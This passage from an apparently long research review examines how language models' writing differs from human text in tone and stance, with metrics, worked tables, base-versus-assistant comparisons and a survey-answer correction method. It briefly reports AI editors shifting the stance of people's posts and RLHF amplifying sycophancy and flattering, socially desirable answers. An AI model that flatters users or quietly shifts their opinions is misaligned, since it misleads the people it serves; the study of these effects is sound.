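| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some of these changes are probably classification errors, and the nearly equal rates for Trump give a rough idea of how many. That many errors can't explain Gemma's results on feminism. GPT-5.6 Luna changed far fewer posts, but on feminism and climate change it changed them in the same direction.

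Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models for a statement about each topic. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the direction of its edits was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about 17 per cent of the variation in editing bias. The models' statements about atheism were favourable, but their edits tended to push posts against it, so an auditor who had only asked for opinions would have predicted the wrong direction.

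The published examples suggest that tone may explain the shifts in stance. Posts in favour of atheism often mock religion, and posts against it often express faith. A model that softens the mockery and adds warmth to the faith will shift both kinds of post against atheism, regardless of what it would write about atheism when asked. Llama 3.1 8B turned a post arguing that God is impossible into one about people limiting God's power. It also turned a sarcastic tweet that called summer ice melt "SO ALARMING" and climate change a hoax into a sincere warning about the climate. A tendency towards earnest, pleasant wording could produce both changes without any leaning on religion or climate policy. These few examples can't settle the question, but scoring the same rewrites for valence as well as stance would test it directly.

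A rewriting study still needs people to do the same task for comparison, since a human editor might also make an angry post more polite. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers gave three recent models the same drafts and comments. The models changed the meaning of the essays much more than the students had, and they roughly doubled the amount of both positive and negative language.

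Subtracting the share of negative words from the share of positive ones can make a text look more positive when both shares have risen in proportion. If 4 per cent of a draft's words are positive and 2 per cent are negative, doubling both shares raises the net score from 2 to 4, although the ratio of positive to negative words is still two to one. Reporting the two shares separately avoids this confusion.

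A model could change the argument even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that the "perks" of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "cons", so America was perhaps not ready for them. In Claude Haiku's version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which contradicts the student's conclusion, but Claude Haiku kept that conclusion.

The evidence so far on whether rewriting makes text more positive is mixed, so it is too broad to claim that language models make writing more positive. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, had older open-weight models improve argumentative texts, including essays from the same collection, and found no positivity bias. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average score fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of 749 texts, 335 became more negative by over 20 per cent of their original score and 211 became more positive by that much.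 The two studies used different models, prompts and scorers, so there's no way to tell which of these caused the disagreement.

*CLEAR* shows why percentage changes are a bad way to report valence. The average change was an increase of 629 per cent, while the median was a decrease of 15 per cent. Valence scores can be close to zero, and dividing by such a score turns a small change into an enormous percentage. The difference y − x avoids this problem because it involves no division.

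### Zero is not the human norm

Ordinary human language leans positive, so a positive bias in a model's output should be measured against human text rather than against zero. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, collected the most common words in 24 bodies of text, including books, tweets, song lyrics and film subtitles, in ten languages. Native speakers rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), with 50 ratings per word. The median word scored above the neutral 5 in all 24 collections, and common and rare words were about equally positive.

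People rated those words in isolation, and Dodds and colleagues stress that not every text is positive. In their analysis, parts of *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* fall below neutral. The human norm therefore varies by genre. In Ha and O'Donoghue's data, people's answers average between 0.11 and 0.49 on VADER, so a model that scored zero would be more negative than people on all four subjects, but the same score might be more positive than what people write on the disability forums.

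### General cheerfulness and favouritism

A model that writes more cheerfully than people about everything has a different tone, but it doesn't necessarily favour anyone. To test for favouritism, the researcher needs human and model texts about at least two targets, such as two political parties or two nationalities. Let h_A and h_B be the average valence of people's texts about targets A and B, and m_A and m_B the model's. The difference of differences is

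D = (m_A − m_B) − (h_A − h_B)

A positive value means the model writes more favourably about A, relative to B, than people do. In this example, people write more negatively about A than about B.

| Writer | Valence about A | Valence about B | A minus B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | |
| Cheerful model | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Model that favours A | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
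| Even model | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |

The first two models describe A equally positively, so an auditor who looked only at A would find the same gap of 0.4 for both, but only the second model has moved A up relative to B.

The even model differs from people because it treats the two targets identically and human texts do not. Whether that is good depends on the targets. If A and B are ethnic groups, the model has probably removed a prejudice, but if A is a famine and B is a harvest festival, it should have kept the difference. The glowing book reviews that Wu and colleagues found are an example of this problem, because a model that praises every book differs most from readers on the books they liked least. The optimistic tweets that He and colleagues found cannot show favouritism without a comparison between targets.

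The test also cancels some scoring errors. If a scorer overrates all machine writing by 0.1, m_A and m_B rise equally and *D* doesn't change. *D* is also unaffected by an error that applies equally to every text about A, such as treating A's name as a negative word. Errors specific to one combination of writer and subject remain, such as failing to recognise people's sarcasm about A.

Estimating *D* requires a larger sample than estimating a simple gap between the model and people, because *D* combines the sampling error of four averages. If valence has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each cell has 200 texts, the margin of error is 0.10 for the simple gap and 0.14 for *D*. Matching the precision of the simple gap takes twice as many texts in every cell.

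*D* can also mislead when the percentage of positive texts about one target is already close to 100. Suppose 90 per cent of people's texts about A are positive and 50 per cent of those about B. A model triples the odds of a positive text for both targets, which gives 96 per cent for A and 75 per cent for B. *D* is about −19 points, which looks like a shift against A, but A's percentage had less room to rise. Comparing odds as well as percentages is a sensible check.

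In *BOLD*'s figures on actors, the change from Wikipedia's sentences to GPT-2's is worse for women than for men, whether measured in points or in odds. The difference of differences is 6.7 points to the disadvantage of women. The odds of an unfavourable portrayal are 4.8 times as high in GPT-2's sentences as in Wikipedia's for men, and 8.0 times as high for women.

### The same tone with a different stance

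A model could match people's valence about A and B exactly and still take the opposite side. Suppose that grieving texts in favour of masks and angry texts against them both have an average valence of −0.4. If people write equal numbers of each and a model writes only the grieving kind, even a perfectly accurate scorer would find the same average valence for both, although the model supports masks in every text and people do so in only half.

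A gap in valence can also come entirely from a difference in stance. Suppose people's texts in favour of a policy average +0.2 and their texts against it average −0.4, with equal numbers of each, so their overall average is −0.1. A model matches people's tone on each side, but 90 per cent of its texts are in favour, so its average is +0.14. The gap of 0.24 could be mistaken for a more cheerful tone, but asking the model to write less cheerfully would be the wrong remedy because the gap comes from its mix of stances.

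Researchers can separate differences in valence from differences in stance by labelling every text for both. They compare the valence of the model's supporting texts with that of people's supporting texts, do the same for the opposing texts, and report the difference in stance separately. If the model rarely argues against the policy, there may be too few opposing texts for the second comparison.

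### Small gaps and unfair ones

A small gap is not necessarily harmless. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a social network where an AI edits people's posts before others read them. In the simplest version, everyone gives a weight λ to their original opinion and the rest to the posts they read, while the AI keeps a share *m* of each opinion and pulls the remainder towards a fixed position of its own. If everyone is also equally influential, the average opinion eventually moves by the AI's one-off shift multiplied by

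(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

With λ at 0.3 and *m* at 0.8, the final shift is 1.6 times the original, because readers absorb the edited opinions and pass them on for further editing. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60 per cent of users relying on Gemma 3 12B, the shift in opinion about abortion grew to as much as 8.9 times the one-off bias. These results come from a model of how people change their minds, and nobody has yet observed the effect on a real platform, but they do mean that the size of a gap in single texts is a poor guide to its consequences.

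To show that a difference in valence is unfair, as in the final row of the table, a researcher needs to justify a standard of fairness as well as measure the difference. Neither the human average nor perfectly equal valence across groups is automatically the right standard.

| Inference from a gap in valence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The texts really differ in tone | Hand-labelled samples from both sources, with separate error rates, and a gap larger than chance produces between samples of human texts |
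| The model causes the gap, and hidden instructions don't | The same test with the product's own instructions removed |
| The model writes more positively than people doing the same task | The same genre, length and content, or human texts that both people and the model revise |
| The model is more positive than people in general | Similar gaps in several genres, and a human reference that includes more than people who chose to post |
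| The model favours A over B | A difference of differences that holds in odds as well as percentages |
| The model takes a different side from people | Stance labels for every text |
| The model is more cheerful whatever side it takes | A gap in valence among texts with the same stance |
| The gap changes readers' opinions | Experiments with readers, or measurements on a real platform |
| The gap is unfair | A stated standard for how the model should treat A and B, and a reason to prefer it to what people write |

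## Finding out which stage of training a difference comes from

Very different training histories can produce the same gap between a model's outputs and human text, so the gap alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Suppose an assistant reviews every book warmly. It may have learned from cheerful web pages, or its developer may have filtered abusive pages out of the training data. The example replies in its instruction tuning may have been polite, the raters may have liked warm answers, or a hidden instruction may call for an upbeat tone. Each explanation needs a different remedy, but no one can tell which is right from the reviews alone.

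Researchers can narrow down which stage a difference comes from by comparing a base model with the assistant made from it, or by checking the post-training data for skew. They can also change one part of the training and see whether the outputs change. This last method gives the best evidence of a cause, but it requires training a model more than once.

### Comparing base models with their assistants

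A base model and its assistant share the same pretraining, so the total gap splits into two parts:

assistant − people = (assistant − base) + (base − people)

Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows how much of its difference from human text arose in post-training and how much was there before. In Wu and colleagues' book reviews, for example, post-training accounts for 76 of the 79 points between Llama 2 Chat and Goodreads users. Santurkar and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to find a shift towards liberal and educated Americans after tuning.

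Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three such pairs on Pew's economic questions. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between each model's answers and people's answers, measured in steps along the scale.

| Model | Free answers: base | Free answers: assistant | Stated percentages: base | Stated percentages: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
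| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The base models matched the public more closely when they answered as individual respondents, but two of the three assistants were clearly better at estimating what the public thinks. Post-training apparently changed how these models answer as individuals without erasing what they had learned about public opinion.

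A much larger comparison supports this. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what each person did. Base models predicted people's behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but the difference grew over successive generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

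Binz and colleagues found that the most likely answer matched people's choices less often after post-training, so lost variety can't be the whole explanation. If these assistants differed from people only by varying less, post-training would not have changed the most likely answer, and it would have matched people's choices at least as often as before.

Post-training moves models closer to people on some tests and further away on others. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared OLMo 2 7B at four stages of training and found that post-training improved its match with the World Values Survey but worsened it on OpinionQA and one other survey. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models are generally more accurate on questions where people disagree, while instruction-tuned models are generally more accurate where people agree. This may be partly because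 evenly spread answers produce false matches.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early comparison from Anthropic, found that training on human preferences made a model's sentiment much more positive towards all racial and religious groups, but that it was harder to say whether bias among the groups had changed. A model can become more positive towards every group and still favour some over others. The paper also attributes some of the apparent differences between groups to its sentiment classifier.

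In fiction, post-training makes text more neutral rather than simply more positive. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue human stories. After post-training, the model wrote fewer sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity, and more neutral ones. The drop was largest for stories from *The New Yorker*, where about 41 per cent of the human sentences expressed one of those three, compared with 23 to 27 per cent in two collections of amateur fiction.

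The study also measured how unevenly a story moves from topic to topic. Compared with the human *New Yorker* continuations, this variation was 8 per cent lower for the base model, 15 per cent lower after instruction tuning and 22 per cent lower by the end of training. Over a third of the final reduction was therefore present before post-training began. The difference between the base model and the first tuned model may not be due to tuning alone, because the base model received only the opening of the story, while the tuned models received a chat request. Comparisons between the tuned models avoid this problem because they all had the same prompt.

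Even a clean comparison of a base model with its tuned version shows only that tuning changed the output, not that the tuning data determined the result. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that tuned models mostly had stronger cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, than their base versions, which suggested that tuning was the cause. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) then swapped the instruction data of two base models and repeated the training with three random seeds. Across 32 biases, the tuned models resembled others with the same base model more than others with the same instruction data. Tuning may therefore bring out tendencies that come from pretraining. Tone may not behave the same way as errors of judgement, but the same swap would test whether it does.

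### The benevolence-bias study

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a shift in models' survey answers towards kinder, safer or more socially approved options. They took 406 questions from the World Values Survey, two long-running American surveys and an international study of decisions about risk. The models answered under persona prompts that described real respondents.

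For a question with *N* options in order of increasing benevolence, the least benevolent option scores 1/N and the most benevolent scores 1. The bias is the model's average score minus people's:

Bias = Σᵢ (i/N)(Fᵢ − Gᵢ)

where Fᵢ is the model's share for option *i* and Gᵢ is people's. The study sorts its questions into six categories, which gives 108 combinations of model and category for its 18 models. (Its main table lists 23 models, so the totals here are the ones the paper states.) The bias was positive in 83 of the 108, with a mean of 0.027.

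That mean is small, equivalent to 5.4 per cent of answers moving from the less benevolent option to the more benevolent one on a yes-or-no question, or about 11 per cent of answers moving one step on a four-option question. The shift is concentrated in two categories. All 18 models scored above people on social desirability (the tendency to present oneself well), and 17 did on harm aversion. Without those two categories, the count falls to 48 of 72. The category closest to valence, which the paper calls emotional softening, had a mean of 0.001. There is therefore evidence that models give more respectable answers than people do, but hardly any that their answers are more cheerful.

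People also flatter themselves in surveys, so the models' answers are more respectable than human answers that were already flattering. However, the researchers had a language model rewrite the questions to stand alone, and only the models answered the new wording. Because the gap is so small, this difference in wording could account for some of it.

Li and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes to find the source of the bias. Tuning raised the bias at four sizes, most at 32 billion parameters, and lowered it slightly at 3 billion. Within the Qwen3 family, the bias grew from about zero at 0.6 billion parameters to a clearly positive value at 32 billion. This growth alone doesn't show which stage caused the bias, since larger models learn more from every stage of training. The comparison of base and tuned versions is better evidence, but it covers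 only one family, and the developers of the closed models don't publish enough about their training for anyone to repeat it on those models.

Size and ability had different effects. Across all the models, those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge and reasoning had slightly less bias, but the scores explained only 16 per cent of the variation in bias. In all three models that allowed reasoning to be turned on or off, turning it on reduced the bias but did not remove it.

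The researchers then rewrote the personas to be selfish, antisocial and tolerant of harm. Three assistants played these characters, but their answers never scored below the human average on social desirability, prosociality or harm aversion. This matters more for simulation than the 0.027 does, because a simulated sample without selfish or antisocial people will understate how many people would cheat or refuse to help. Li and colleagues conclude that alignment has reduced the models' ability to imitate less benevolent people. That is plausible, but the test they report used only assistants. Giving base models the same personas would show whether the models had this ability before alignment.

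### Correcting for the default answer

The proposed correction needs no retraining. It works on the probabilities of the answer options, in four steps:

1. Ask the question with the persona and record the probability of each answer.
2. Ask it again with only "You are a survey respondent." The result is the model's default prior.
3. Divide each probability from the first step by the default probability raised to a power α.
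4. Divide the results by their sum, so that they add up to one.

As a formula, this is

P*(a) ∝ P(a | persona) / P(a | neutral)^α

The correction has no effect when α is 0 and removes the whole prior when α is 1. Suppose the question is whether the respondent would return extra change that a cashier gave them by mistake, and the persona is a rather selfish man.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona | 0.80 | 0.20 |
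| Default prior | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Persona divided by the square root of the prior (α = 0.5) | 0.843 | 0.632 |
| Corrected answer, α = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Corrected answer, α = 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

If 57 per cent of real men like him say yes, an α of 0.5 is exactly right. An α of 1 overshoots by 26 points and makes him far less honest than such men claim to be. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3 32B, where all six categories were close to the human average at an α of about 0.5 and several fell below it at 1.

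The method assumes that the default prior is bias, but some of it is knowledge. Suppose the persona is an ordinary person, 90 per cent of ordinary people say yes, and the model gives yes a probability of 90 per cent with or without the persona. The method lowers this correct answer to 75 per cent at an α of 0.5 and to 50 per cent at 1. Whenever the persona makes no difference, the formula is equivalent to raising the temperature to 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α is 0.5. Part of the improvement could therefore come from flattening the answers. The study found that changing the temperature barely affected the bias, which is evidence against this explanation, but a test at an equivalent temperature would settle the question.

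A researcher also can't tell when to stop without human answers to compare with. A sensible check is to choose α on half the questions and test it on the other half. The researcher should also check that the spread of the corrected answers matches that of the human answers, since it can differ even when the average shift is zero. The method also needs answer probabilities, which many current assistants no longer return.

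### Which replies raters prefer

If post-training makes text more positive, the preference data should help explain why. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined two widely used collections: PRISM, which contains ratings by people from 75 countries, and UltraFeedback, which relies on AI feedback. In both, the preferred replies were more positive on average than the rejected ones, and the gap was larger in PRISM.

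With over 130,000 replies in one collection and 500,000 in the other, even a trivial gap would be statistically significant. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found slightly more joy and love in chosen replies and slightly more anger in rejected ones, but sentiment barely helped predict which of two replies a rater would choose.

A weak preference can still have a large effect on the model. Developers commonly use the ratings to train a reward model, which gives every reply a score *r*, and assume that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

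P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters choose the warmer of two otherwise equal replies 55 per cent of the time, the warm reply's score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Further training then favours high-scoring replies, with a penalty β for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, it multiplies the odds of the warm reply by

e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of the warm reply rise by a factor of 7.4. A model that began by writing each reply half the time would end up writing the warm one 88 per cent of the time, although raters prefer it only 55 per cent of the time. This is the theoretical endpoint for two replies that differ only in warmth, whereas real replies differ in many ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly argues that a systematic bias in the comparisons towards agreeing with the user passes into the reward, which can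 then amplify it.

Preference data may affect tone more than stance. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that the preferred and rejected replies in UltraFeedback and another popular collection usually took the same stance and differed in tone, length or style. Training on such pairs therefore provides little signal about which stance to take, but some about how to write.

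### Changing the training signal

The most direct evidence about tone comes from a Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users leave on about 0.1 per cent of the Meta AI chatbot's replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a Llama 3 assistant using rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions. The versions differed only in the weight given to the predicted reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

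They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. Love reactions rose from roughly 100 per 100,000 replies to 110 at the lower weight (up 9.7 per cent) and 128 at the higher one (up 28 per cent). A sentiment classifier and a reading of the replies both showed a more positive tone. Reply length changed by at most 2 per cent, so longer replies don't explain the result.

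Because only the weight changed, the reward caused the change in tone. It also made goodbyes more common, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 and 2.8 per cent. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had typed gibberish, and its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. These results don't prove that ordinary ratings make other assistants cheerful, since a heart is a much more emotional signal than a professional rater's choice between two answers.

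To test how instruction data affects stance, Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks. Neither dataset was meant to teach a political position, but in a sample on the study's topics, 72 per cent of WildChat's replies were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. Training on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's share of neutral replies about immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised that share by one point and the share of supportive replies by 15.

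Training on preferences afterwards changed much less, and the paper calls the effect minimal. That slightly understates it, because on climate change two of the three training methods raised support by 20 and 27 points. The researchers also wrote pairs of replies with opposite stances and reversed which one counted as preferred. One method then shifted the model strongly when the preferred stance was already common in its replies, but only partway when it was rare. Another hardly shifted it in either case. A developer can therefore get different results from the same preferences by choosing a different algorithm.

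Changing the training signal can also bring a model closer to people. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model further trained on human responses in psychology experiments, on experiments it had not seen. It matched people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. The problem evidently lies in what post-training rewards, which for most developers is something other than resemblance to people. Removing an unwanted preference is harder. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) retrained reward models on examples that countered superficial preferences, such as one for long replies, and reduced their average miscalibration by only 6.9 per cent.

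### Web text, filtering, personas and prompts

Some of the positive tilt probably predates post-training. Dodds and colleagues found that ordinary language leans positive, and a model that learns to predict it should lean the same way. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) reports how models rated the feeling of winning or losing money on a scale from −50 to 50. A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, averaged about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it, whereas people in a similar experiment rated gains and losses about equally strongly. Most of the assistants also rated winning more strongly than losing. The researchers call the base-model result preliminary, and it comes from a single model that they did not compare with its own assistant version.

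Written text can also idealise the world in ways unrelated to tone. Bian and colleagues asked models to invent characters for a chatroom. Professionals make up 10 per cent of the world's workers but 52 per cent of the mentions of occupations in a large collection of books. They made up between 27 and 62 per cent of the invented characters. Farm and elementary workers are 40 per cent of the workforce but were at most 6 per cent of the characters. The characters' occupations match the books much more closely than the workforce, which suggests that the difference comes from pretraining, although the researchers call their evidence correlational.

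Removing abusive pages from the pretraining data may make the final assistant more toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), adding more toxic text to the pretraining data made the base model more toxic, but after the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on more toxic text produced less of it. A filter's effect on the base model can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the assistant, so anyone studying valence would have to measure both.

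The difference may also come from the character that post-training creates. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant as a character that the model writes, drawing on what it learned about emotion from human text. The researchers found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotions. The "loving" pattern was active just before the reply in all 12 of their test scenarios, including a burglary and a stolen promotion. When they strengthened or weakened such patterns, the model's stated preferences changed. These results identify a mechanism in the finished assistant, but not the training stage that made the assistant usually warm.

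Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an assistant asked to answer as a Republican may be writing as the assistant character imitating a Republican, so that every persona would be filtered through that one character. They also offer a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes outputs less varied. Their results fit either explanation. The assistants roughly doubled the differences between groups, but loss of variety alone can do that, because a model that always gives each group's majority answer widens the gap between groups that lean opposite ways.

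Prompt wording also changes the size of the gap. In the benevolence study, the three models that Li and colleagues tested were most benevolent when they answered as themselves, less so when they played a person, and least when they predicted what that person would choose. The models stayed above the human average under all three framings, so wording doesn't explain the whole shift. But wording could easily distort a comparison in which the base model continues an interview and the assistant follows an instruction. Adding a condition in which the assistant continues the same plain text would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

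For the most widely used assistants, only the developer can compare versions of the model from before and after each training stage, because companies don't release the base models. Outsiders can still measure the gap between the model's outputs and human text, vary the prompt and inspect public preference data.
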